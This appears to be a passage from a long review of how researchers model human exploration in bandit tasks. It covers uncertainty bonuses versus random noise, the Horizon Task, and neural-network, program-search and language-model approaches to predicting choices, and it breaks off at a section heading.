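Guo and Yu explain that players in an ordinary bandit game choose the better-looking arm more often and so learn more about it. The arm they know less about is therefore usually the one that looks worse. When a player picks that arm, an attempt to learn about it looks the same as a careless key press. Collecting more of these choices hardly helps, because an uncertainty bonus and a low inverse temperature both predict more plays of the worse-looking arm.

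Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) separated information-seeking from random choice by deciding the player's first few choices in every game. Samuel Gershman (2018) instead separated them by their effects on the shape of a choice curve.

### Shifting the curve or flattening it

The probability of choosing option 1 rises in an S-shaped curve as its estimated lead over option 2 grows. An uncertainty bonus shifts this curve sideways, because the player will choose the less-known option even when its estimated value is somewhat lower. Thompson sampling keeps the midpoint in place but flattens the curve when the player is less certain of the options' values.

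To put this in symbols, suppose the player's beliefs about the two options are bell curves with means Q₁ and Q₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Three quantities matter:

V = Q₁ − Q₂ (difference in estimated value)

RU = σ₁ − σ₂ (relative uncertainty)

TU = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) (total uncertainty)

A UCB player with a bonus of c per unit of uncertainty picks option 1 when Q₁ + cσ₁ is larger than Q₂ + cσ₂, that is, when V + c·RU is above zero. If normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s is added to V + c·RU, the probability of picking option 1 is Φ((V + c·RU)/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

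A Thompson player draws one value for each option. The difference between the draws follows a bell curve too, with mean V and standard deviation TU, so option 1 wins with probability Φ(V/TU). Gershman's regression puts all the terms together:

P(option 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

Noisy UCB has w₁ = 1/s, w₂ = c/s and w₃ = 0. Thompson sampling has w₁ = w₂ = 0 and w₃ = 1. If only w₁ is nonzero, choices depend on the value gap alone, much as they do under softmax. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* describes the formula as the exact form of the simplest hybrid of UCB and Thompson sampling.

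The table shows how often each rule picks A in four situations. The UCB player here has w₁ and w₂ both at 0.5.

| A's lead in estimated value | Standard deviations of A and B | Thompson sampling | Noisy UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 92% | 84% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 74% | 98% |
| 0 | 1 and 3 | 50% | 16% |

For Thompson sampling, total uncertainty is √2 in the first row, so the choice probability is 92% (from 2/√2 = 1.41). In the second row, total uncertainty is √10, so the probability falls to 74% (from 2/√10 = 0.63). The third row gives the same probability as the second because total uncertainty doesn't depend on which arm is the uncertain one, whereas UCB's prediction does.

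*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this division holds only for two arms. Suppose two arms have estimates of 1 with standard deviations of 1, and a third has an estimate of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 5. The third arm's draw is the highest about 45% of the time, so Thompson sampling chooses the least-known arm most often, even though its estimate is the lowest. With three or more arms, researchers can't treat Thompson sampling as purely random exploration.

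### What the regression found

Gershman ran two experiments. According to his published data files, the first had one arm with a variable payoff and one with a fixed payoff, while both arms varied in the second. If the player knows what the fixed arm pays, relative uncertainty (RU) and total uncertainty (TU) are equal in size, so the test depends entirely on whether uncertainty shifts the choice curve or flattens it. With two variable arms, RU and TU can differ. For example, before the player has tried either arm, TU is at its highest and RU is zero. In both experiments the curve shifted and changed slope, and the hybrid described the choices better than either pure rule.

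The second data set has become a standard test case. Its players, recruited online and paid a flat $1.50, each played 20 games of 10 rounds. Each arm's mean came from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and payoffs varied around that mean with a standard deviation of about 3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, refitted the regression to 45 of these players and got average weights of w₁ = 0.025, w₂ = 0.140 and w₃ = 0.877. The value of w₁ is close to zero, and w₃ is not far from the 1 that Thompson sampling requires.

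The weight of 0.140 has a substantial effect because uncertainty in this game can be as high as 10 points. After a player with exactly these weights has played one arm once, the standard deviation for that arm is 3, while the untried arm's is still 10. If both arms have an estimate of 0, the player chooses the untried one 84% of the time. The two become equally attractive only when the tried arm's estimate reaches about 9 points. The other weight has more effect later in the game. The player chooses an arm with a 2-point lead 68% of the time after playing each arm once, and 83% of the time after playing each five times.

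Zhang and colleagues also predicted each person's choices from fits to everyone else's. Softmax alone gave a typical choice a probability of 0.675. Adding an uncertainty bonus raised this to 0.708, and adding perseveration as well raised it to 0.715. Gershman's hybrid regression, which has no term for perseveration, reached 0.720. These results support some kind of uncertainty bonus much more strongly than they support Gershman's hybrid over a softmax with a bonus and perseveration.

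People vary widely around these averages. The fitted spread of w₂ between people is as large as its mean, so if the weights follow a bell curve, roughly one person in six avoids uncertainty. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, fitted the regression to each of 44 players separately and found three clusters. Thompson sampling described many players well, and others used a mixture. They suggest that people differ in how complex a strategy they can learn. When they trained neural networks under tighter and looser limits on complexity, the networks' regression weights covered much of the range seen in people. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes up the same idea with the same data.

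The hybrid result also holds in larger samples. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) reports a mixture of directed, random and undirected exploration across two studies with 985 people in total. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* proposes that people approach uncertainty in most situations but avoid it when overall uncertainty is highest, because their capacity to learn is limited. If so, a constant w₂ is too simple, because it averages over the two tendencies.

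### The Horizon Task

Gershman's test relies on a model of what the player believes in every round. The Horizon Task, which Wilson, Geana and colleagues introduced, relies much less on such a model because the experimenter controls what the player sees before the choice being analyzed.

Each game has two slot machines with payoffs between 1 and 100 points. In the usual version, the machines' average payoffs differ by 4 to 30 points, and each machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8. In the first four rounds, the computer tells the player which machine to play. In half of the games the player sees two payoffs from each machine, and in the rest the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other. The player then makes either one or six free choices, and knows in advance how many.

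The analysis focuses on the first free choice, when players in long and short games have the same kind of information and differ only in how many choices remain. What the player learns from that choice can improve five more choices in a long game, but a short game ends before the player can use it.

Both kinds of exploration are measured by how choices change from short games to long ones. When the player has seen one machine more often than the other, directed exploration is the increase in how often they pick the machine they have seen only once. When the player has seen both equally often, neither machine offers more information, so random exploration is the increase in how often they pick the one with the lower average payoff. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that subtracting behaviour in short games is meant to remove differences between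 people that don't depend on the length of the game. Some people generally like or dislike ambiguity, and some are erratic in everything they do.

The standard model of the first free choice is a softmax with a bonus:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + b)/η)]

ΔR is A's average payoff so far minus B's. ΔI is 1 if A is the less-seen machine, −1 if B is, and 0 if the player has seen them equally often. The information bonus α and the decision noise η are both in points, and b is a preference for one side of the screen. A higher η means noisier choices, the opposite of a higher inverse temperature. Suppose the less-seen machine has paid out once, giving 50 points, and the other has averaged 54. With no bonus and noise of 4, the player picks the less-seen machine 27% of the time. With a bonus of 6 and noise of 8, the player picks it 56% of the time.

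The original study found that both measures rise in long games, and later studies have repeatedly found the same. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) show these increases as a sideways shift of the choice curve when information is unequal and a lower slope when it is equal, the same two signatures that Gershman looked for. There is also evidence that the measures reflect different processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

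### Showing people the same game twice

The rise in η means only that the standard model predicts first choices less well in long games. People may choose more randomly in those games, or they may respond to something the model leaves out. For instance, if a player avoids any machine whose latest payoff was below 40, a model that uses only average payoffs would count some of that player's choices as random.

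Wang and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* by secretly repeating games. Their 65 students played about 150 games each, and every set of four instructed rounds appeared twice, several minutes apart, with identical payoffs. A player who follows any fixed rule based on those payoffs will choose the same machine both times. If the noise is instead fresh each time and the player picks the lower-average machine with probability p, the two choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 20%.

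The students' behavior fell between these two predictions in both short and long games. In Wang and Wilson's model, a repeatable response to the payoffs accounted for 14% of the noise variance (uncertainty range 5% to 29%), so up to 86% could be random. In simulations, however, their method underestimated the standard deviation of the repeatable part by about a third. Correcting for this would raise its share of the variance to roughly a quarter.

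The repeatable and unrepeatable parts grew by about the same proportion in long games. Wang and Wilson take this as a sign that the noise itself may not change. If a player gives less weight to payoffs, every other influence becomes relatively stronger and choices look noisier. In the model, halving the weight on payoffs has the same effect as doubling the noise. An earlier analysis of choices and response times also found that most of the change was in the signal-to-noise ratio and little was in how readily people commit to a choice.

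The same algebra applies to the information bonus, α, because it is measured in points. If a player comes to value points half as much but stays equally interested in information, both the fitted bonus and the noise will double. A rise in both parameters could therefore come from a player caring less about points, though it may look like an increase in both information-seeking and random exploration.

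### Looking for structure with neural networks

Repeating a game controls for what happened within it, but not for earlier games or gradual changes in strategy. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, addressed this with flexible models and far more data. They pooled Horizon Task studies with 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74, who played 169,376 games in person, and they excluded nobody. Here too, the information bonus and the noise were higher in long games. On average, each rose by about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes across participants, so if those changes follow a bell curve, about two people in three showed an increase.

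They reasoned that the standard model has only three parameters for each horizon, so any pattern those parameters can't capture is counted as noise. A neural network can learn many more patterns. If the extra noise in long games is unrecognised structure, a network should improve predictions more for long games than for short ones, and the difference in predictability between the two should shrink.

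Luo and colleagues trained seven kinds of network. Some received the four instructed rounds all at once, some processed them in order, and some used the attention mechanism found in language models. The researchers trained each network on 80% of the games, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the last 10%.

The networks fitted clearly better than the standard model, as measured by McFadden's pseudo-R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the model's log-likelihood to that of a baseline with a constant probability of choosing the right-hand machine, so a model no better than the baseline scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The standard model scored 0.217. The networks, which were also given the participant's identity, scored between 0.312, for a network with only two hidden units, and 0.385. The standard model gave a typical choice a probability of 0.58, and the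 networks gave it 0.62 to 0.65.

The difference between horizons hardly changed. The table shows how often players chose the option a model rated more likely. Where there were several networks, the figure is their average. The gaps are in percentage points and are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Short games | Long games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
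| Networks, players not identified | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Standard, fitted to each player | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks, players identified | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Standard, first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 11.3 |
| Networks, first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Networks with memory of earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

When the networks were given each player's identity, their accuracy was about two points higher than that of individual fits of the standard model in both short and long games. This suggests that they captured some structure the standard model missed, but no more of it in long games, where exploration was useful. The gains in accuracy are modest compared with the jump in pseudo-R². Players contributed about 120 games each on average, which is few for separate fits at each horizon, so the standard model's predictions may often have been overconfident. Log-likelihood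 heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so some of the networks' advantage may come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than newly discovered habits.

In the first-game comparison, the networks did worse than the standard model in both short and long games. The gap between the two kinds of game narrowed because the networks' performance fell more in the short ones, so the figures don't support Luo and colleagues' reading of the narrower gap as a hint that the networks recovered some structure in long games. The test set also held only about 140 choices, so a few of them could account for the difference. The comparison does show that first choices in long games were less predictable before anyone had practised.

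To look for the influence of earlier games, the researchers let some networks carry their internal state from one game to the next, with a learned weight between 0 and 1. The learned weights were between 0.02 and 0.25, and the gap remained. But the state summarised only the instructed rounds of earlier games, not the player's later choices, so this test would have missed a habit such as alternating between left and right from game to game.

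Within long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, which fits the idea that people explore early. But the sixth and last free choice was still less predictable than the single free choice of a short game, even though there was no later choice to explore for in either case. Part of this difference may have arisen because, in testing, the network used its own predictions of the earlier free choices instead of the player's real ones, so its errors could accumulate.

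The paper's title overstates its argument. Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap does not by itself prove that the choices are random. Where people looked, whether they fidgeted and how bored they were could all have determined their choices, but nobody recorded these things, so no network could learn from them. Luo and colleagues do show that the horizon effect remains under a richer model of the recorded payoffs and conditions. Together with the results from the repeated games, this makes it unlikely that most of the noise comes from a rule about the displayed payoffs that the models missed.

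### How the learning model changes the answer

Even in a well-controlled task, the estimated size of the uncertainty bonus depends on what the researcher assumes about learning. Guo and Yu reanalyzed data from a three-armed variant of the Horizon Task. In half of the games, the six instructed rounds showed one option four times, another twice and the third not at all. Most people then chose the unseen option about two thirds of the time.

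In the learning model that allows for change, the fitted bonus was 4.05 points per point of uncertainty. Uncertainty in this model is typically between 10 and 20 points, so the bonus is 40 to 80 points, which equals or exceeds the estimated rewards. The model attributed over half of the first free choices to uncertainty. An error-correcting model with a bonus for rarely seen options attributed fewer choices to uncertainty and more to reward. A Bayesian model with fixed beliefs attributed more choices to chance than either of the other models.

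Guo and Yu conclude that a poor learning model hides directed exploration and exaggerates randomness. Their learning model predicts later choices better, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the exploration bonus is so large partly because, in their fits, the estimate for a neglected option falls towards a value far below zero. With the average fitted values, an option that starts at 40 falls to about 2 after six rounds in which the player never sees it. People still choose it, and the model can fit those choices only with a very large bonus. A learning model without this decline can explain the same choices with a much smaller one.

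The same problem appears with simulated players, whose rules are known. Zhang and colleagues wrote programs that played by UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, then fitted the usual models to their choices. Each time they increased the UCB player's uncertainty bonus in two-armed games of 300 rounds, its fitted inverse temperature fell. A lower inverse temperature is normally read as more random choice, but this player had no random component after its opening moves, so the drop came from more directed exploration. The fit still detected a positive uncertainty bonus at every setting.

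In a restless four-armed task, the fit wrongly gave the simulated UCB player a bonus of −10, as if it avoided uncertainty, while human players had a fitted bonus of 0.9. This probably happened because the simulated rule and the fitted model define uncertainty differently. In the simulated rule, an arm's uncertainty depends mainly on how often the player has tried it since the start, whereas in the Kalman filter used for the fit, it grows again whenever the player chooses a different arm.

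Gershman's regression had similar trouble with the simulated players in his own task:

| Player | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Simulated UCB | 0.07 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| Simulated Thompson sampling | 0.06 | −0.32 | 0.18 |

In theory, UCB should have a w₃ of zero and Thompson sampling a w₃ of 1. The simulations gave nearly the opposite result, and by these numbers people resemble the UCB player more. The derivation assumes that the player's beliefs are those of the Kalman filter, but the simulated players formed their beliefs differently, so the simulations don't refute it. The Thompson player, for example, also had to learn how variable the payoffs were. Since it is also unknown whether human beliefs match the filter, a w₃ near 1 is weaker evidence for Thompson sampling in people than the derivation suggests.

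The ε-greedy player ignores uncertainty, yet its fitted uncertainty bonus rose from 2 to 27 as its share of random choices rose from 60% to 90%. This happened because of the same scaling problem as in the Horizon Task. The models measure the bonus relative to the influence of reward, so when reward has almost no influence, even a trivial tendency to choose uncertain options produces a very large bonus. Comparing bonuses between groups therefore requires first checking whether the groups differ in noise.

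### What ends up in the noise parameter

A noisy fit may reflect random exploration, in which players vary their choices more when they can gain from it. The rise of η with the horizon is the best evidence for this. A noisy fit may also mean that the model assumes the wrong learning rule. Guo and Yu cite an earlier study by Yu and Huang in which people seemed to spread their choices in proportion to each option's chance of being right. Once the researchers allowed for beliefs that shift with every chance run, the same people turned out to be choosing the option they believed likelier each time.

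Lapses are another source of random choice. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* models them with a separate parameter, ε, in a task with three options. The player picks any option at random with probability ε, whatever its value, and otherwise follows the softmax. The paper treats these random picks as "value-free" random exploration, but the same formula would describe momentary inattention equally well.

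Softmax noise and lapses differ most when the choice is easy. Softmax noise has little effect when one machine is 30 points ahead, but lapses are as likely there as at any other gap. Suppose a player choosing between two machines has true softmax noise of 4 points and guesses at random in one round out of five. A model without lapses would need noise of about 5 points to match this player's choices at a gap of 4 points, and about 14 at a gap of 30. The fitted noise therefore depends on which gaps the experimenter used.

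Low effort is harder to isolate, because it can appear as more lapses, less weight on reward or cruder learning. Subtracting the results of short games from those of long ones removes its effect only if people try equally hard in both, and they may not. Players get only one free choice in a short game, whereas they get six in a long game and might reasonably give the first one less thought. That would raise the noise in long games even if players didn't intend to explore.

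Wang and Wilson let students who played well leave sooner, which gave them a reason to try. They also excluded 15 of the original 80 students because their last choices in long games were not clearly better than chance, but including them did not change the main results. This check detects only students who have mostly given up. A student who guessed in half of the games and picked the better machine 90% of the time in the rest would be right about 70% of the time and would pass more often than not.

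## What neural networks predict that standard models miss

A standard model may predict someone's choices badly because the person chooses partly at random, or because the model leaves out something the person does. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, suggest using a neural network to find out which. With enough examples, a network can learn almost any rule that connects past choices and payoffs to the next choice, without anyone writing it down first. If the network predicts new choices much better than the standard model, the standard model is missing something. If it does no better, most of the remaining error is probably due to randomness in the person's choices.

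Researchers mostly use recurrent networks for this. Like a standard model, a recurrent network carries some numbers from round to round and updates them after each payoff. In a standard model, the numbers are the estimated values of the options and the researcher chooses the update rule, whereas in a recurrent network, training determines both what the numbers represent and how they change. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues fitted an early network of this kind to human choices in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019). Their aim was for the network to behave like the participants, even where the participants played badly. They think it beat standard models partly because it could keep track of a long history, and people look for patterns in past events even when the events are random.

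Ger and colleagues tested the logic on 300 simulated players, who followed three different rules in a game with two successive choices per round. For each rule, the network predicted the players' choices better than anything except the rule itself. The researchers then supposed that only one of the three rules was known, and used how much better the network predicted than that rule to identify players who followed another. This classified 86% of players correctly, compared with 70% for a simpler statistical model. In real data from 54 people, a standard model predicted the choices of those with low IQ scores less well. Using the network, the researchers found no more patterns that the model had missed in these choices than in those of high scorers, so they provisionally conclude that the low scorers were mostly noisier.

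Networks and standard models have to be compared on people or sessions not used in training. With too little data, a network can predict worse than a simple model, as happened when Luo and colleagues used only each person's first game of the Horizon Task. A network's score is therefore a minimum for how predictable people are, since more or richer data might raise it.

### Replacing a model one part at a time

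*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) used networks to find out where a standard model goes wrong. The 862 participants chose among four options with drifting payoffs of 1 to 100 points, mostly in five blocks of 150 rounds. They earned £12 an hour with no bonus, but still learned the task well, getting on average about two thirds of the way from random play to always picking the best option. Every block had its own payoffs, so a network could not do well by memorising when each option was good.

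The researchers trained every model on 690 people, used 86 others to choose settings such as network size, and tested the models on the remaining 86, where guessing would score 25%. They started with the best of 48 versions of error correction, a six-parameter version that includes forgetting and perseveration. Then they replaced its parts with networks and compared the results with an unrestricted recurrent network.

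| Model | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best standard model | 60.6% |
| Networks in place of its equations | 60.8% |
| The same, with access to the estimates for all options | 65.4% |
| Networks with a separate memory | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

In the first step, the networks received the same information as the equations they replaced. For example, the network that updated an option's value received only the old value and the new payoff, but it could combine them in any way. It learned a rule close to ordinary error correction, and the gain of 0.2 points was not statistically significant. A better formula for combining the old value and the new payoff would therefore not have helped.

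The second step added 4.6 points by letting the update depend on the other options. A payoff of 50 can then count for more when the other options seem to be worth 10 than when they seem to be worth 90.

The third step added the last 2.9 points. In the standard model, an option's estimate is both the record of its past payoffs and the value that drives the next choice. The final hybrid separates these roles by adding one memory network that summarises past rewards and another that summarises past choices. Neither drives a choice directly, but the reward memory changes how much value the model gives to the next payoff. After fitting, an option's new value depended only on the payoff it had just produced and the state of this memory, not on its old value, so the model doesn't use error correction.

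The main component of the reward memory worked like a setting for how sensitive people were to payoffs. It rose slightly after large payoffs and fell after small ones. When it was high, people were more likely to repeat a choice that had paid well and to switch away from one that had paid badly. It also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times. Other components tracked either the last few payoffs or the rewards over the whole block.

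The model with memory also behaved more like people when it ran on its own. People stayed with one option for 6.9 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 for this model and 4.5 for the model from the first step. People also tended to go through all four options in four rounds, much as Navarro and colleagues' participants went through six. People did this 5.4 times on average, the model with memory 4.6 times, and the model from the first step 2.7 times. In a softmax model without an uncertainty bonus, such a sweep can only be a series of random departures from the best option, so some of the exploration that the model attributes to chance is orderly.

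None of the 48 standard versions had an uncertainty bonus, so the 7.7-point lead is over error-correction models and might be smaller against the best Bayesian model. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted each model once for the whole group. Unlike the standard model, a recurrent network can still adjust to a person's style from the first few choices, and part of its lead may come from that. The researchers concluded from further analyses that this adjustment may contribute to their main results but does not explain them.

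### Networks small enough to read

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a separate network to each individual and kept the networks small enough to understand. Each unit holds one number that the network carries from round to round. In three tasks with monkeys, rats and mice, networks with one to four units predicted choices as well as larger networks did and outperformed more than 30 standard models. Although these networks carry few numbers between rounds, those with one or two units still have 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in the standard models.

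Because of these weights, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal to outperform the standard models, and the human data had only 150 to 200 choices per person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then trained a small "student" network for each person to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A probability of 0.7 is more informative than a single choice, so the student needs less data. For one mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

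The human tasks were a three-option game in which the best option occasionally changes (1,010 people), a four-option game with drifting payoffs (918) and a game with two choices per round (1,961). Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people best, so human choices seem to depend on more quantities than animal choices do, at least in these harder tasks. Networks with two to four units still predicted choices better than every standard model with the same number of quantities. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvements were modest.

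To see what a small network has learned, the researchers plot how its numbers change after each possible outcome. One monkey's network showed an unusual response to unrewarded choices. In most standard models, the value of an unrewarded option falls towards zero. In the network, it moved towards the value of the other option:

Q_chosen ← Q_chosen + α₀(Q_other − Q_chosen)

Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.2, the other has 0.3, and α₀ is 0.2. After a miss, ordinary error correction with the same rate lowers the chosen option's value to 0.16, but this rule raises it to 0.22. The miss makes the monkey more indifferent between the options instead of making it less likely to repeat its choice. A standard model with this rule added predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

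In the human game with drifting payoffs, a reward sometimes lowered the values of the options the person had not chosen. Adding the effects found in the human networks to standard models improved those models too.

### Earlier rewards that encourage switching

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes DataDIVER, a system that searches for models written as short computer programs. A language model repeatedly edits programs, and the system keeps those that predict choices best. A second stage simplifies the programs without letting their predictions fall below a set standard. The simplest programs fitted on a page and were shorter and less complex than the researchers' own models.

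The human data came from Eckstein and colleagues' game. The system searched for programs using data from half of the participants, and the researchers tested the programs on the other half. They fitted parameter values separately for each person on some blocks and tested them on others. The best programs gave a typical choice a probability 5.8 percentage points higher than the best handcrafted model did, and came within 0.9 points of a recurrent network. Since the handcrafted model also had separate parameters for each person, differences between people can't account for most of what it misses. In four data sets from rats, flies and monkeys, the gains were only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

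At first sight, the programs seemed to use error correction for the chosen option. When the researchers removed parts of the code, however, they found that the latest payoff could simply replace the old value. The values of the other options moved gradually towards a running average R of recent rewards from all options:

Chosen option: Q ← r

Other options: Q ← Q + d(R − Q)

Under this rule, an option's latest reward makes the player more likely to repeat the choice, but its earlier rewards make the player more likely to switch. Each new payoff replaces the earlier rewards in the option's own value, but those rewards still raise R, which makes the alternatives look better. Suppose every value and the running average start at 50, all rates are 0.3, and the player picks A twice. The table shows A's resulting lead over the other options.

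| Payoffs from A | Lead under error correction | Lead under the program's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80, then 60 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 40, then 60 | 0.9 | 10.4 |

People behaved as the program's rule predicts. Kasenberg and colleagues estimated how the rewards from each of the last ten rounds affected the chance of repeating a choice. The latest reward had a strong positive effect, and the nine before it had negative effects. In a related analysis of the same data, Eckstein and colleagues had found that people were more likely to stay with an option if its payoff had just risen.

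They describe this as if people expected the rise to continue. The payoffs in this game have no momentum, so expecting this would be a mistake. The program's rule produces the same behaviour without any expectation about trends. Both accounts fit people's choices, so the choices alone do not show which is right.

The task also doesn't justify replacing the old value entirely. With this game's drift and noise, an ideal learner who kept playing one option would give its latest payoff a weight of about 0.49 and the one before it about 0.25. People are right to rely heavily on the latest payoff, but they should still give earlier ones some weight.

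Two of the programs also contained an odd form of perseveration, in which a single different choice erases the habit of choosing an option. In the data, people who left an option for one round were more likely to return to it the longer they had stayed with it, up to about five rounds, but the chance of returning fell after longer runs. The handcrafted model predicted that this chance would keep rising.

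These checks confirm that the programs describe these choices well, but the checks used the same data set as the search, so a new experiment would be a stronger test. Kasenberg and colleagues call the programs candidate hypotheses that may not match what the brain does. The model a search starts from can also affect what it finds. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), searches on a planning task mostly rediscovered known mechanisms when they started from simple models, but one that started from a richer model added a new rule for switching after certain outcomes.

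### Networks that learn to earn points

The models so far describe what people do, without explaining why anyone would play that way. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation, that people explore as well as they can with limited computing resources. Its networks train on simulated games to earn as many points as possible, without copying human choices, and there is a limit C on how much information their weights can hold:

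maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to KL(q ‖ p) ≤ C

H is the number of choices in a game. KL(q ‖ p) measures the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), needed to get from a standard starting distribution of weights, p, to the trained distribution, q.

Changing C alone produces different styles of exploration. When C is below about 100 nats, the networks play noisily, roughly like a softmax player. Above that, their choices look increasingly like Thompson sampling, and from about 1,000 nats they also show a small uncertainty bonus. Gershman's regression needs three weights to describe this range.

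The paper then compares this model with the regression on Gershman's 44 players. The model had a Bayesian information criterion of 5,563, against 6,159 for the regression, and described 32 players best. With the penalties for extra parameters included, that difference over 8,800 choices is like raising the typical probability a model assigns to a player's choice from about 0.70 to 0.73. Raising C in the networks also reproduces a finding from the Horizon Task, that adolescents' directed exploration increases with age while their random exploration stays the same.

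Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*. They used a four-option game with drifting payoffs and varied the number of units in their networks from 48 to 576. Larger networks showed more directed exploration, and the largest came closest to the human level. But people switched options in 29% of rounds, about twice as often as any group of networks, and earned about as much as the networks did. Limited capacity may help explain how people explore, but it does not easily explain why they switch so much, because the smallest networks switched in only 15% of rounds.

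### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

All these models are built for one task or a few similar ones. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model, Centaur, on 160 psychological experiments, including many bandit tasks. They wrote out the experiments as text, including the instructions, more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and the results of those choices. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, on this text to predict the choices.

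Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of 0.64 for people whose data it had not seen, compared with 0.57 for specialised cognitive models, and it beat those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in a three-option bandit task that was not in its training data, with a typical probability of 0.66 against 0.38 for the specialised model. However, that model was a weak baseline, because its parameter values came from the two-option Horizon Task and it scored only slightly above the 0.33 expected from guessing. In the main comparison, the specialised models were also limited to one set of parameters for everybody, although researchers usually fit such models to each person.

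Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is easier than playing a whole game, because the model sees what the person actually chose after each wrong prediction, so its mistakes don't build up. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play the Horizon Task by itself, so that it had to build on its own choices. It averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and showed a similar level of directed exploration.

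Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found larger differences. In their simulations of the Horizon Task, the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur's play the way it affects people's. Centaur also did not improve as much as people do over long games. These results can be consistent with those of Binz and colleagues, because a player can have a human-like information bonus on average without raising it in long games.

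They also tested a two-option game in which the better option pays off 80% of the time and the options swap places after round 50. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated error-correcting learner better than the original Llama model did. But when the two models played the game themselves, Llama behaved more like the learner, and Centaur adapted less well to the swap. In some runs Centaur chose the first option every time, and in others it seemed to choose at random.

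Centaur may still be useful for checking how much of a data set is predictable. In a study of choices between products, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple model did not. The pattern they found led them to a new simple model that fitted as well as Centaur. But Centaur does not yet reliably play bandit tasks the way people do, so it is not ready to replace participants in them.

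### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

A model can predict choices well without using the information that produced them. Xie (2026) showed this in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, using simulated players whose rules were known. In one condition, the players estimated the drifting payoffs of four options by error correction. They chose the option with the highest estimate 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise, so apart from the random picks, their choices depended entirely on rewards.

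Xie first trained models on the players' choices without their rewards. A fine-tuned language model still gave a typical choice a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 when it also had the rewards. It could predict this well without them because players stay with options that pay well, so their past choices reveal a lot about the rewards.

Next, Xie tested models trained with rewards by replacing each player's past rewards with another player's and leaving the choices unchanged. If a model relies on rewards as the players do, this swap should make its predictions much worse. The table shows the typical probability the models gave to a choice before and after the swap.

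| Predictor | Own rewards | Another player's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The players' true rule | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Recurrent network | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Rewards mattered a lot to these players, but a researcher who had only the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, might conclude that they hardly did. A simple error-correcting model predicted the choices less well than any of the networks, at 0.57, but the change in its probabilities after the swap was closer to the true rule.

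The simple model had an advantage here because the players actually used error correction. In a second task, where players could generalise from one location on a map to its neighbours, the language model predicted choices better than the simple model and also responded more faithfully to the swap. A model can therefore predict well and have the right mechanism, but researchers have to test for the mechanism separately. They can't compare a model's mechanism with the true rule when the players are real people, because nobody knows what that rule is.

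This makes the behavioural checks by Eckstein, Kasenberg and their colleagues more important than the accuracy scores. The negative effect of earlier rewards appears in a simple regression on people's choices, so the evidence for it does not depend on a neural network. The claim that people replace old values instead of correcting them goes beyond this evidence, because another mechanism might produce the same pattern.

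### The case for simple models

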